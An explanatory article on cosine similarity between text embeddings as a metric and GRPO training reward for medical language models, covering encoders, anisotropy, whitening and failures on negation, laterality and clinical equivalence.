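# Cosine similarity between text embeddings as a metric and a training reward in medicine

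## How a text becomes a similarity score

Cosine similarity between text embeddings scores one text by comparing it with another. A program called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that places the text near others used in similar ways. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which ranges from −1 to 1. In medicine, a language model usually writes one text and an expert writes the other, called the reference, such as a radiologist's report or a tutor's explanation of an exam answer. Researchers use the score to grade medical language models and sometimes to train them.

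*Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Nicolson, Dowling and colleagues, 2023) uses this sentence from a radiology report as a reference: "Right lower lobe opacity is worrisome for consolidation, possibly due to pneumonia." An opacity is a pale patch on the image, and consolidation means that the lung's air spaces have filled with fluid or pus. A model might describe the same X-ray like this: "Opacity in the right lower lobe is concerning for consolidation, potentially indicative of pneumonia." A clinician would respond to both sentences in the same way, but only eight of the second sentence's fourteen words appear in the first.

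### From words to an angle

The first step, tokenising, cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words stay whole, while rare ones are split into several pieces. In *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing*, Boecking, Usuyama and colleagues (2022) compared the vocabularies of three medical encoders. "Pneumonia" is one piece in all of them. ClinicalBERT, whose vocabulary comes from Wikipedia and books, splits "opacity" into "op-acity" and "pneumothorax" (air trapped around the lung) into "p-ne-um-oth-orax", whose pieces have no medical meaning of their own.

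The encoder then assigns each piece a vector, typically several hundred numbers long, and repeatedly adjusts it based on the other pieces. The vector for "lobe" in "right lower lobe" therefore partly reflects the two words before it. Many medical encoders are based on BERT, a network trained to predict hidden words from the words around them.

A sentence now has a dozen or more vectors, but cosine similarity uses only one per text. Reducing them to one is called pooling, and the usual method is to average them. If a text had only two pieces, with vectors (6, 2) and (2, 4), the average would be (4, 3). Another method is to take the largest number in each position, which would give (6, 4). A third is to put a special marker at the start of the text and keep only the marker's vector, which the network has adjusted based on the text that follows. Nicolson and colleagues did this with CXR-BERT,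 the chest X-ray encoder that Boecking and colleagues built, and then passed the vector through a small second network to shorten it.

For two pooled vectors a and b, the score is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

If the reference has the embedding (4, 3) and the generated sentence has the embedding (15, 8), their dot product is 4 × 15 + 3 × 8 = 84 and their lengths are 5 and 17. The score is 84/(5 × 17) = 84/85, or about 0.99. The second vector is more than three times as long as the first, but this doesn't affect the score, which depends only on direction. If changing "pneumonia" in the reference to "tuberculosis" produces a sentence at (5, 12), that sentence scores 56/65, or about 0.86, against the original reference. A sentence at (−3, 4) is at right angles to the original reference and scores 0.

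These vectors are invented, but the scores are realistic. CXR-BERT scored the paraphrase 0.99, the tuberculosis version 0.86, and a sentence about congestion in the lung veins −0.03. 0.86 seems high for the wrong disease, but an encoder's scores are not necessarily spread evenly from −1 to 1.

### Training texts to lie close together

BERT on its own is surprisingly poor at measuring sentence similarity. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) compared cosine rankings of sentence pairs with human ratings of similarity. Averaged over seven test sets, the rank correlation (times 100) was 54.81 for BERT's averaged vectors and 29.19 for the marker's vector. Averaged GloVe vectors, an older kind that ignores context, reached 61.32. Training a model to predict hidden words evidently does not ensure that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors.

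Reimers and Gurevych addressed this by training on pairs of sentences. Both sentences go through the same encoder, and training adjusts its weights according to how the two relate. They used about a million pairs already labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Less than twenty minutes of training raised the correlation to 74.89.

Another of their recipes works on triplets: an anchor a, a sentence p that belongs with it and a sentence n that does not. The quantity to minimise is

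max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 1, 0)

If p lies at distance 2 from the anchor and n at 2.5, the loss is 0.5, and training keeps moving the vectors until n is at least one unit farther from the anchor than p.

CXR-BERT got its pairs from the layout of radiology reports, which usually have a findings section (what the image shows) and an impression section (what it amounts to). Boecking and colleagues trained the encoder to match each findings section with the impression from the same report, against the impressions of the other reports in the batch. In one direction, the loss for a single report is

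−log( e^(s_own/τ) / Σ e^(s_j/τ) )

Here s_own is the dot product of the findings vector with the report's own impression, the sum runs over every impression in the batch, and τ is a constant set at 0.5. In a batch of two, if the findings score 0.9 with their own impression and 0.1 with the other patient's, the fraction is 0.83 and the loss is 0.18. If the other patient's impression scores 0.8, the fraction falls to 0.55, the loss rises to 0.60, and training pushes the two patients' vectors apart. The matching uses only the information about which sections came from the same report, and no clinician marks a difference as serious or trivial.

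CXR-BERT is a domain encoder, meaning one trained on medical text. Its training data were abstracts of biomedical papers, hospital notes and chest X-ray reports. A general encoder learns from everyday text, which uses language differently. Boecking and colleagues point out that radiology reports often state that a finding is absent, whereas hardly anyone captions a photograph by saying there is no dog in it. On RadNLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one report sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, ClinicalBERT reached 47.67% accuracy after fine-tuning and PubMedBERT, trained on biomedical papers, reached 57.71%. CXR-BERT reached 60.46%, and 65.21% after further training alongside the X-ray images.

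Domain training helps, but the model still misclassifies about a third of the pairs. The test also uses a trained classifier on top of the encoder, which cosine similarity alone does not have.

### Why counting shared words was not enough

Before embeddings, the standard way to score generated text was to count the words and phrases it shared with a reference. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures what share of the generated text's word sequences (usually one to four words long) also occur in the reference, and penalises very short outputs. ROUGE, which comes from summarisation, mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the generated text. Both take little compute, are easy to reproduce, and work tolerably well for texts with one natural wording.

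Free text rarely has one natural wording. In *BERTScore* (2019), Zhang, Kishore and colleagues give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher against this reference than "consumers prefer imported cars". The X-ray sentence raises the same problem. For each version of it, the table below shows the hand-counted share of two-word sequences that also occur in the reference, along with two scores from Nicolson and colleagues. The RadGraph score compares extracted clinical facts.

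| Version of the reference sentence | Shared two-word sequences | CXR-BERT cosine | RadGraph score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 3 of 13 (23%) | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Wrong lobe ("middle" for "lower") | 9 of 11 (82%) | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Wrong disease ("tuberculosis") | 10 of 11 (91%) | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0 of 5 (0%) | −0.03 | 0.0 |

Word overlap scores the correct paraphrase far below both errors, while the cosine scores it highest, which is the argument for using embeddings. But this is a single sentence, chosen by researchers who were proposing the cosine as a reward, so it illustrates the idea without showing how often the cosine ranks texts correctly.

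In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions. They chose a small encoder partly because having a large language model judge every answer is slow and expensive.

Three other scores often appear alongside the pooled cosine. Each is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the generated content that is in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference content that is in the generated text).

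BERTScore compares the two texts piece by piece, without pooling. For each piece of the reference, it finds the highest cosine with any piece of the generated text, then averages these values to get recall. It computes precision the same way, starting from the pieces of the generated text. According to the review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, this could match "no pneumothorax seen" with "no evidence of collapsed lung", but it can also reward plausible but false statements.

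CheXbert (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) is a program that takes a chest X-ray report and labels each of 14 observations, such as pneumonia or fracture, as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned ("No Finding" can only be present or not mentioned). To compare two reports, researchers run it on both and compare the labels. Its F1 score of 0.798 is close to a radiologist's 0.805, but its labels don't include tuberculosis or specify which lobe a finding is in.

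RadGraph F1 compares reports in more detail, using an extraction model that Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, trained on 500 reports annotated by radiologists. The model extracts entities, which are body parts and observations (present, uncertain or absent), and the relations between them, such as "located at". *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes the score as the average of two F1s, one for matching entities and one for matching relations. Entities must match in both wording and type, which probably explains why the paraphrase, with "worrisome" changed to "concerning", got only 0.5 on the related score in the table.

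### From metric to reward

All of these numbers can serve as metrics, which score finished outputs without changing the model. A bad metric misleads readers of the results table, but they can still check the reports themselves. A reward is a number that the model is trained to increase, so errors in the reward affect what the model learns.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MRG-R1*, trained a medical vision-language model with a reward made of three word-overlap scores, BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr. On MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of American hospital reports, the CheXbert F1 of the model's reports fell from 19.45 to 12.72 (out of 100). Precision hardly changed, but recall dropped from 16.51 to 8.56, so the model correctly reported about half as many findings as before. On IU X-Ray, a much smaller collection, the same reward raised F1 from 6.52 to 22.97, though a reward based directly on CheXbert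 F1 raised it to 44.81.

Wang and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for this kind of work. One round goes as follows:

1. The model writes several reports for the same X-ray. Wang and colleagues used four.
2. A reward function scores each report.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the report's advantage.
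4. An update makes reports with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Limits on the size of the update, and a penalty for straying from a fixed earlier version of the model, keep the change small.
5. The process starts again with new X-rays.

In symbols, for rewards r_1 to r_G,

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + δ)

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Older methods train a second network to estimate how good an answer should be for a given prompt. GRPO uses the group average in its place, so that, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage is entirely a matter of how an answer compares with its peers.

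Nicolson and colleagues trained with an earlier algorithm, but their CXR-BERT scores can serve as an example of a group of four. If a model wrote the paraphrase, the two wrong versions and one that leaves out the location, the mean reward would be 0.8875 and the standard deviation 0.077.

| Draft | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.99 | +0.1025 | +1.33 |
| Wrong lobe | 0.92 | +0.0325 | +0.42 |
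| Wrong disease | 0.86 | −0.0275 | −0.36 |
| Location missing | 0.78 | −0.1075 | −1.39 |

This standard deviation divides the sum of the squared differences by four. *OR Else* (2026) notes that conventions differ, and dividing by three would shrink every advantage by about 13%. The drafts would still be ranked in the same wrong order. The draft that names the wrong lobe has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. The draft that is merely incomplete is penalized much more than the one that names a disease the radiologist did not suspect.

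Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Four drafts with rewards of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87 are nearly equal, but the top one gets an advantage of 1.34, slightly more than the paraphrase got for a clearly higher reward. If these small differences reflect phrasing rather than clinical content, the model learns to favor certain phrasing.

A clinician could do the scoring in step two instead, and would presumably have ranked the four drafts differently. But training requires thousands of such judgements, and no hospital will supply them. This raises the question of when the score can replace a clinician's judgement, and the answer may well differ between evaluation and training. Comparing two models requires the score to be right on average over hundreds of reports, while GRPO requires it to consistently rank a handful of very similar drafts of the same report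 in the right order.

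## What the cosine of two embeddings measures

Researchers use the angle between two embeddings to measure how alike two texts are, both when grading models and when training them, but some ways of training an encoder make that angle partly arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* using recommender systems, which are simple enough to analyze with exact algebra.

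### When training leaves the angle open

A recommender system can predict whether a user will watch a film by taking the dot product of the user's vector and the film's vector. Training adjusts the vectors until these dot products match the viewing records. Engineers often use the cosine between two films' vectors to measure how similar the films are, although training fits only the dot products between users and films.

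Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (2, 1). The predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. Now stretch the first axis of the film vectors threefold and shrink the user's first coordinate to a third. The films are at (3, 1) and (3, −1), the user is at (2/3, 1), and the predictions are still 3 and 1. But the cosine between the films is now

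(3 × 3 + 1 × (−1)) / (√10 × √10) = 8/10 = 0.8

Dividing the films' first coordinate by three and multiplying the user's by three would make the cosine −0.8. Viewing records could not show which of the three values is right, because all three versions give the same predictions.

In the general case, X is the table of users and items, and the model approximates it by XABᵀ. The rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. Let D be a diagonal matrix, which multiplies each hidden dimension by a factor of its own. Then

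(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ

D cancels out of the predictions but not out of the cosines, because it can stretch some axes more than others. Rotating all the vectors together, or stretching every axis equally, would leave the cosines unchanged.

Whether training allows uneven stretching depends on the regulariser, a penalty that discourages large numbers. Steck and colleagues compare two common ones, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and λ sets the strength:

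- penalty on the product: λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- penalty on each factor: λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The product penalty depends only on ABᵀ, so D cancels there too and the scale remains arbitrary. In linear models, this penalty is equivalent to dropout, the common practice of randomly hiding parts of the input during training, and it often predicts new data better than the alternative. When the model has as many hidden dimensions as items, one permitted choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. Every item is then similar only to itself, which Steck and colleagues call "quite a bizarre result".

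Penalising each factor fixes the scale, because the penalty now changes when an axis is stretched. In the film example, the squared entries add up to 9 before the threefold stretch and 21.4 after it. If only the first axis can change, the total is lowest at a stretch of about 1.19, where the films' cosine is 0.17. This solution is unique, but it is selected for keeping the vectors short, which has no obvious connection with whether the films are alike. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique solution gives the best similarities.

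In a simulation, 20,000 users chose among 1,000 items that fell into five clusters. Three reasonable rescalings of the embeddings under the product penalty, and the single solution under the other penalty, gave very different cosine similarities between the items.

All of this concerns linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, since different layers may have different regularisers, but they report no experiment testing this.

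How much this problem affects text encoders depends on how they were trained. BERT on its own is vulnerable, at least in principle, because a further layer of weights turns its output vectors into guesses at the hidden words, and that layer can compensate for a stretched axis just as the user's vector did. An encoder trained by comparing texts with each other has no separate weights that can compensate. Both vectors come from the same network, so stretching an axis threefold multiplies its contribution to every dot product by nine, which changes the training loss.

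Bouhsine (2026) replies more generally in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that if training holds every item vector to length one, the model isn't free to stretch the vectors unevenly, because that would break the constraint. Rescaling the vectors to length one after training doesn't help, because the stretch has already changed their directions. Bouhsine concedes that the problem is real for recommenders trained on plain dot products and for deep networks whose layers each rescale their inputs. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Steck and colleagues also blame the training rather than the cosine, and the first remedy they propose is to train on cosines.

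This answers the original objection fairly well for encoders trained on cosines, but it doesn't give the score a fixed zero. The loss used to train CXR-BERT to match findings with impressions depends only on the differences between the scores in a batch, so scores of 0.9 and 0.8 produce the same loss as 0.4 and 0.3. Training of this kind rewards putting the scores in the right order but does little to constrain their absolute values.

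### The part that every text shares

Many encoders produce vectors that point in broadly the same direction, whatever the texts are about. Researchers call this anisotropy. In the simplest picture, every vector is the sum of a shared component and an individual part at right angles to it. Let the shared component have length 3 and the individual parts length 1. If c is the cosine between two individual parts, the cosine between the whole vectors is

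(9 + c) / (√10 × √10) = (9 + c)/10

Two unrelated texts, with c = 0, score 0.9, and two texts whose individual parts point in opposite directions, with c = −1, score 0.8. As c goes from −1 to 1, the score rises only from 0.8 to 1.

The table gives the average cosine between randomly paired texts for several encoders. The figures for sentences come from Parupudi (2026), *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*. The figures for clinical documents come from Mikkelsen (2026), *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction*, which used medical transcriptions, published case reports and synthetic notes.

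| Encoder | Trained to compare texts | Random sentences | Random clinical documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 0.996 | – |
| BERT-base | no | 0.549 | 0.926 |
| ClinicalBERT | no | – | 0.930 |
| BioBERT | no | – | 0.958 |
| E5-large | yes | 0.696 | – |
| BGE-base | yes | 0.316 | between 0.65 and 0.92 |
| BioLORD | yes | – | 0.300 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | yes | 0.018 | – |

Training on medical text evidently doesn't prevent anisotropy. BioBERT and ClinicalBERT were both trained this way, and they give almost any two clinical documents a cosine similarity above 0.9. BioLORD is also a biomedical encoder, but its training explicitly spreads the vectors out.

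BERT-base's score for unrelated pairs also rises from 0.549 on sentences to 0.926 on clinical documents. Clinical documents share a subject and a style, and averaging over hundreds of words probably removes most of what distinguishes one from another. So the score of an unrelated pair depends on the kind of text as well as on the encoder.

Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) measured the shared component directly in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*. For each of 38 encoders, they averaged the vectors of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. Without a shared component, the vectors would largely cancel and their average would be close to zero. The average vector's length was 0.85 for a large E5 model, 0.72 for the medical encoder MedEmbed-small, 0.59 for one version of BGE-base and 0.19 for all-MiniLM-L6. For vectors of length one, the average cosine between random pairs is the square of this length,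 so random pairs of Wikipedia sentences would average about 0.72 with the E5 model and 0.04 with MiniLM. These values are close to those in the table, which come from different sentences.

E5's cosine scores are high and fall in a narrow range, even though the model was trained on cosines. Hugging Face's *e5 large* page attributes this to E5's low temperature of 0.01. The temperature is the constant τ that divides the scores in the loss. If the right text scores 0.80 and a wrong one 0.75, the loss is 0.31 at a temperature of 0.05 but only 0.007 at 0.01. At the lower temperature, the loss is already so small that training does little to push the wrong text's score towards zero. In an online discussion, *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, E5's developer adds that the lower temperature improved the ranking of texts in preliminary experiments.

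### Whether the order survives

High scores are harmless if their order is still right. The formula above preserves the order because (9 + c)/10 increases with c. The narrower range doesn't change GRPO's advantages either, because they depend only on how each score compares with the rest of its group.

But the formula holds only if all the individual parts are equally long. If the shared component has length 3 and two texts have individual parts that point in the same direction with lengths 1 and 3, their cosine is (9 + 3)/(√10 × √18), or 0.894. An unrelated pair with individual parts of length 1 has a cosine of 0.9, so the shared component has reversed the order of the two pairs.

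Real encoders differ in how well their cosines rank text pairs by similarity. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) tested three encoders without further training. BioBERT gave texts from different domains an average cosine of 0.756, but its scores still had a rank correlation of 0.762 with human ratings on BIOSSES, a set of biomedical sentence pairs. PubMedBERT averaged 0.910 across domains, close to its 0.946 within them, and its rank correlation was 0.633. ELECTRA, a general encoder, averaged 0.917 across domains and had a rank correlation of 0.289.

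Parupudi's study is the broadest attempt to find out when cosine gets the order wrong and whether another formula does better. It covers nineteen encoders and nineteen parameter-free ways of comparing vectors. Its seven datasets contain sentence pairs that people labelled for degree of similarity, for paraphrase, or for whether one sentence implies the other.

One alternative, the rank-based metric, replaces each coordinate with its rank within its own vector and then correlates the ranks. The vectors (100, 1, 2, 3) and (100, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.9996 because the two 100s dominate the calculation. Their ranks, (4, 1, 2, 3) and (4, 3, 2, 1), have a correlation of 0.2 because each 100 now counts only as the largest of four coordinates.

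Parupudi calls an encoder crowded if a single coordinate accounts for more than 1% of the variance between texts. Nine were crowded, including GPT-2, where one coordinate accounted for 41%. On the crowded encoders, the cosine's average rank correlation with the human labels was 0.324, and the rank-based metric's was 0.053 higher. On the ten well-spread encoders, the cosine averaged 0.602, and even using the best alternative for each encoder and dataset raised this by only 0.001.

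Parupudi tested whether the crowded directions were the cause by removing the ten directions with the most variance from each encoder. On the crowded encoders, the cosine's correlation rose to 0.417 and the advantage of the alternatives shrank by 87%, compared with only 10% when ten random directions were removed. This is good evidence that the crowded directions were the cause, though the removed directions may contain other things too. On the well-spread encoders, the same removal lowered the cosine's correlation by 0.014, so their leading directions held useful information.

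These results distinguish two problems that are often both called "anisotropy". A component that is the same in every text mostly raises cosine scores overall, while a direction that varies widely between texts for reasons unrelated to meaning does more to distort the ranking of those scores. E5-large, for example, gives random sentences a cosine of 0.696, but no coordinate accounts for more than 0.2% of its variance, and it belongs to the well-spread group.

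Ai (2026) is more favourable to alternatives in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, which proposes a score called recos. Recos divides the dot product by the value it would have if both vectors' coordinates were sorted. Two vectors get a perfect score when their coordinates are in the same order of size, so (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 9) score 1, whereas their cosine is 0.92. Ai found that recos correlated better with human judgments than cosine did across 11 embedding models, including modern general-purpose ones. This doesn't strictly conflict with Parupudi's finding, because Parupudi didn't test recos and the gain could be consistent but very small. For an encoder trained to compare texts, changing the formula seems to matter little.

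The cosine can't capture differences in meaning that the encoder missed. PAWS, one of Parupudi's datasets, contains pairs made by scrambling words, so two sentences can share nearly all their words but differ in meaning. Even with well-spread encoders, the cosine's correlation with the PAWS labels was 0.236, and the alternatives to cosine added nothing. Radiology reports contain many such pairs, since a single "no" or "left" can change the diagnosis or the side.

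Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, took pairs of sentences that use the same word and used the cosine between BERT's two vectors for that word to predict whether it had the same meaning in both. They counted a cosine of 0.8 or more as "same", because that cut-off worked best on their training pairs. For the most frequent words, human experts judged the meaning to be the same in 54% of pairs, but only 25% of pairs reached the cut-off.

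The likely reason is that BERT's vectors for a frequent word are spread over a larger region, so two uses of it lie farther apart. Adding word frequency to a linear model as a simple correction hardly helped, raising the share of variation in human ratings that the model explained from 44.3% to 44.6%. The problem applies most directly to BERTScore, which matches texts word by word. Zhou and colleagues did not test pooled sentence vectors or encoders trained to compare sentences, so their result provides little evidence about the scores that medical researchers now use as rewards.

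### What centring and whitening repair

Centring subtracts a component that every vector shares. In the worked example, this restores the scores exactly, so unrelated texts score 0 and opposite texts score −1.

On real encoders, centring corrects the overall level of cosine similarity but changes little else. Ren and colleagues removed the shared direction and tested the encoders on hundreds of tasks. On classification, 29 of the 38 encoders improved by more than the study's threshold for a clear effect, and none got clearly worse. But the gains were small. Among five encoders that they examined in detail, the average score changed by between −0.05 and +0.69 percentage points. Encoders with a large shared component were also over-represented, because Ren and colleagues added more of them after seeing early results. Small gains would be expected if the shared component mostly affects the level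 of cosine similarity, which matters little for these tasks.

Choosing which average to subtract is difficult in practice. Judging by the table, clinical documents have much more in common with each other than ordinary sentences do, so subtracting an average taken from Wikipedia would probably leave much of the shared component in the embeddings of radiology reports.

Whitening centres the vectors and also rescales them so that every direction has the same variance. In Steck's terms, it amounts to choosing one particular D. That choice makes sense if the high-variance directions are noise and the low-variance ones are underweighted, but in a well-trained encoder some directions may have high variance because they carry useful information. Full whitening lowered the average score of each of the five encoders Ren and colleagues tested, by 5.18 points for the large E5 model and by 0.64 to 1.79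 points for the others.

In Mikkelsen's clinical experiment, whitening helped some encoders and hurt others. Each query had one correct document among 100 and scored 1 if that document came first, 1/2 if it came second and so on, or 0 if it came below tenth. Whitening raised BioBERT's average score from 0.396 to 0.592 and ClinicalBERT's from 0.229 to 0.436. It slightly lowered the averages of all six encoder set-ups in the group already suited to retrieval, with BGE-base falling from 0.872 to 0.826.

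Whitening makes up about half of BioBERT's shortfall, but a general encoder trained for search still scores far higher without any correction. BERT-base, which has the same architecture as BGE-base but was not trained for search, scored 0.250. Mikkelsen concludes that the training objective matters more than the medical domain, but notes that the encoders also differ in other ways.

The size of the whitening effect is less certain. Each transform was computed from only 80 documents, while the vectors had at least 768 dimensions, so the result depended heavily on a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. For several encoders, changing this constant turned a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain.

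### What a score of 0.9 can mean

Interpreting a cosine of 0.9 requires knowing how unrelated texts of the same kind score with the same encoder. Random pairs of clinical documents average 0.930 with ClinicalBERT, so a score of 0.9 suggests that two documents have less in common than a typical random pair. The average with BioLORD is only 0.300, which makes 0.9 a strong sign of shared content.

The same cosine can correspond to very different human ratings of similarity, depending on the encoder. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six encoders on general English sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another, so a cut-off chosen for one encoder may be useless for another. All six nevertheless ranked the pairs about equally well, with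 rank correlations between 0.813 and 0.864. In *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*, an online discussion of the GTE encoder, users complain that unrelated sentences score 0.79. The reply is that the encoder learned to rank relevant documents above irrelevant ones, and that its scores serve that purpose.

Tacheny therefore fitted a curve for each encoder that converts cosines into human ratings. On new pairs from the same benchmark, the converted scores were off by 0.013 to 0.039 on average. On two datasets where people had rated sentences under different instructions, the error was 0.064 to 0.140. A hospital that wanted a score of 0.9 to have a clinical meaning would need clinicians' ratings of its own kind of report. The curve still couldn't correct an encoder that puts two drafts in the wrong order, because it always rises.

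Some developers train an encoder only to rank pairs of texts by similarity, with no target cosine for each pair. *QureRadEmbed* (2026) did this for radiology reports, ranking pairs by how closely they agree clinically.

The cosine is also a sum of one term per axis, so the total doesn't show which axes contributed, and rescaling it can't recover that information. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) whitened a set of word vectors and rotated them until many of the axes had recognisable meanings. After this, "ultraviolet" and "light" had a cosine of 0.485, of which 0.296 came from an axis for the spectrum, 0.030 from one for chemistry and, unexpectedly, 0.014 from one for boxing.

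For clinical text, what two embeddings differ on matters more than how high their cosine is. Suppose two vectors of length one are identical except for opposite signs on one axis, which holds 5% of each vector's squared length. Their cosine is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If that axis encoded which lung is affected, the two reports would contradict each other on that point and still score 0.90. Another pair could also score 0.90 because of many small differences in wording.

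CXR-BERT gave the report with tuberculosis in place of pneumonia a cosine of 0.86, probably because radiologists write about the two diagnoses in similar ways and the encoder therefore places them close together. It doesn't seem to score everything highly, since it scored an unrelated sentence near zero, although one sentence is weak evidence.

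## Relatedness, similarity and clinical equivalence

Two reports can be about the same subject, mean nearly the same thing, or be interchangeable for a doctor's purposes. These are different relations, and two texts can have one without the others, but a reader may infer any of them from a cosine of 0.9. Even when all three hold, both reports can be wrong about the patient.

### Four relations

Two texts are related if they are about the same subject. They are similar in meaning to the degree that their content overlaps. They are clinically equivalent if they support the same decisions about the same patient. A text is correct for the patient if it matches the patient's condition, whether or not it agrees with other texts. The table compares three sentences with "Small left pneumothorax".

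| Sentence | Related | Similar in meaning | Clinically equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chest tubes drain air from around the lung" | yes | slightly | no |
| "Small right pneumothorax" | yes | mostly | no |
| "Small amount of air around the left lung" | yes | yes | yes |

A high cosine doesn't guarantee that two texts are even related. In *Correlation Is Not Enough*, PubMedBERT gave cortisol and stock-market volatility a cosine of 0.932, not far below the 0.966 it gave cortisol and "stress hormone".

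Texts on the same subject can also contradict each other. One paper may find that a biomarker is associated with a disease, while another finds no association after adjusting for other factors. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) searched for papers that contradict a given biomedical claim. Their embedding-based search scored 0.023, on a scale where 1 means a correct paper always came first. A system that combined keyword search, a negation filter and a trained contradiction detector scored 0.750.

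*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) rescales the standard scale for similarity in meaning to run from 0 to 1. A pair of texts gets 0.2 if they share only a topic, 0.6 if they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, and 0.8 if they differ only in unimportant details. On this scale, 0.6 is a reasonable score for two texts that differ only in whether the pneumothorax is on the left or the right. An encoder can therefore do well on a similarity benchmark and still give a fairly high score to an error that would lead to a chest tube being placed on the wrong side.

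An answer can match the reference and still be incorrect, because the reference can be wrong. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) is a test of questions about hospital records, with mostly software-generated reference answers. Stinard, an emergency physician, audited 120 of the questions and found defects in 56% of their reference answers. Eight reference answers in the full test attributed a relative's disease to the patient. References written by experts are presumably better, but they can still omit a finding, and a model that correctly reports that finding then receives a lower similarity score.

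### "Tired" and "fine"

*Reconstructing impaired language using generative AI for people with aphasia* (Adikari, Alahakoon and colleagues, 2025) used cosine similarity as its main measure of accuracy. Aphasia is a language impairment caused by brain injury, and people who have it often say the wrong word or can't find the right one. The study used 1,982 utterances from interviews in which 180 people with aphasia talked about their stroke and recovery. Annotators had already marked the wrong words and supplied the intended ones.

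The researchers replaced each wrong word with a placeholder and asked GPT-4o to reconstruct the sentence, giving it five examples of each type of error and the previous six utterances of the conversation. They then used a BERT-based sentence encoder to compare each reconstruction with the annotators' version. The average cosine similarity was 0.80, which they reported as 80% accuracy.

In one example, the person meant "I feel tired now" and the model wrote "I feel fine now", with a cosine of 0.89. In another, "I don't feel good" became "I feel good", with a cosine of 0.88. The researchers considered the change from "He kicked the ball again" to "He hit the ball again" acceptable, but its cosine was lower, at 0.87. Any threshold low enough to accept that change also accepts the two serious errors.

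These scores are better read as illustrations than as measurements. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the examples or show how common such errors are. The same table also lists a cosine of 0.92 for two identical copies of "I'm ready to eat", which should score exactly 1. Two speech pathologists rated 40 reconstructions, and their average scores for preserving the meaning were 4.17 and 3.90 out of 5, so most were probably acceptable.

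"Tired" and "fine" both fit the gap in "I feel … now", and BERT's training tends to place words that fit the same gaps close together. Adikari and colleagues suggest that retaining more of the conversation helps the model choose the right word. That may reduce errors, but it doesn't help cosine similarity detect the ones that remain.

### Changing one detail

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in a single detail. The texts in each pair below are similar in meaning but could lead to different decisions.

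| Detail | Minimal pair | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Evidence of tumour" / "No evidence of tumour" | Whether the patient needs cancer treatment |
| Side | "Left pneumothorax" / "Right pneumothorax" | Where the chest tube goes |
| Severity | "Trace effusion" / "Large effusion" | Whether to drain the fluid |
| Dose | "Morphine 2 mg" / "Morphine 20 mg" | Whether the dose is safe |
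| Timing | "Stroke this morning" / "Stroke in 2019" | Whether to start emergency treatment |
| Certainty | "Pulmonary embolism" / "Possible pulmonary embolism" | Whether to order another scan first |
| Omission | "Infection, allergic to penicillin" / "Infection" | Which antibiotic to give |

Negation is the most widely tested of these. In one example, *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) used the general encoder GTE-large to compare a reference answer with several other sentences. The language model's answer was closest to the reference, and the negation of the reference was second.

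Cao ran a much larger test on ten general encoders, using everyday sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether the original sentence's embedding was closer to that of its negation or its partner. The negation was closer in about 23% of pairs that people had rated between 0.8 and 1, and in 52% of those rated between 0.6 and 0.8. For example, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" had a cosine of 0.96 with its negation in BGE-base, but 0.88 with a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96.

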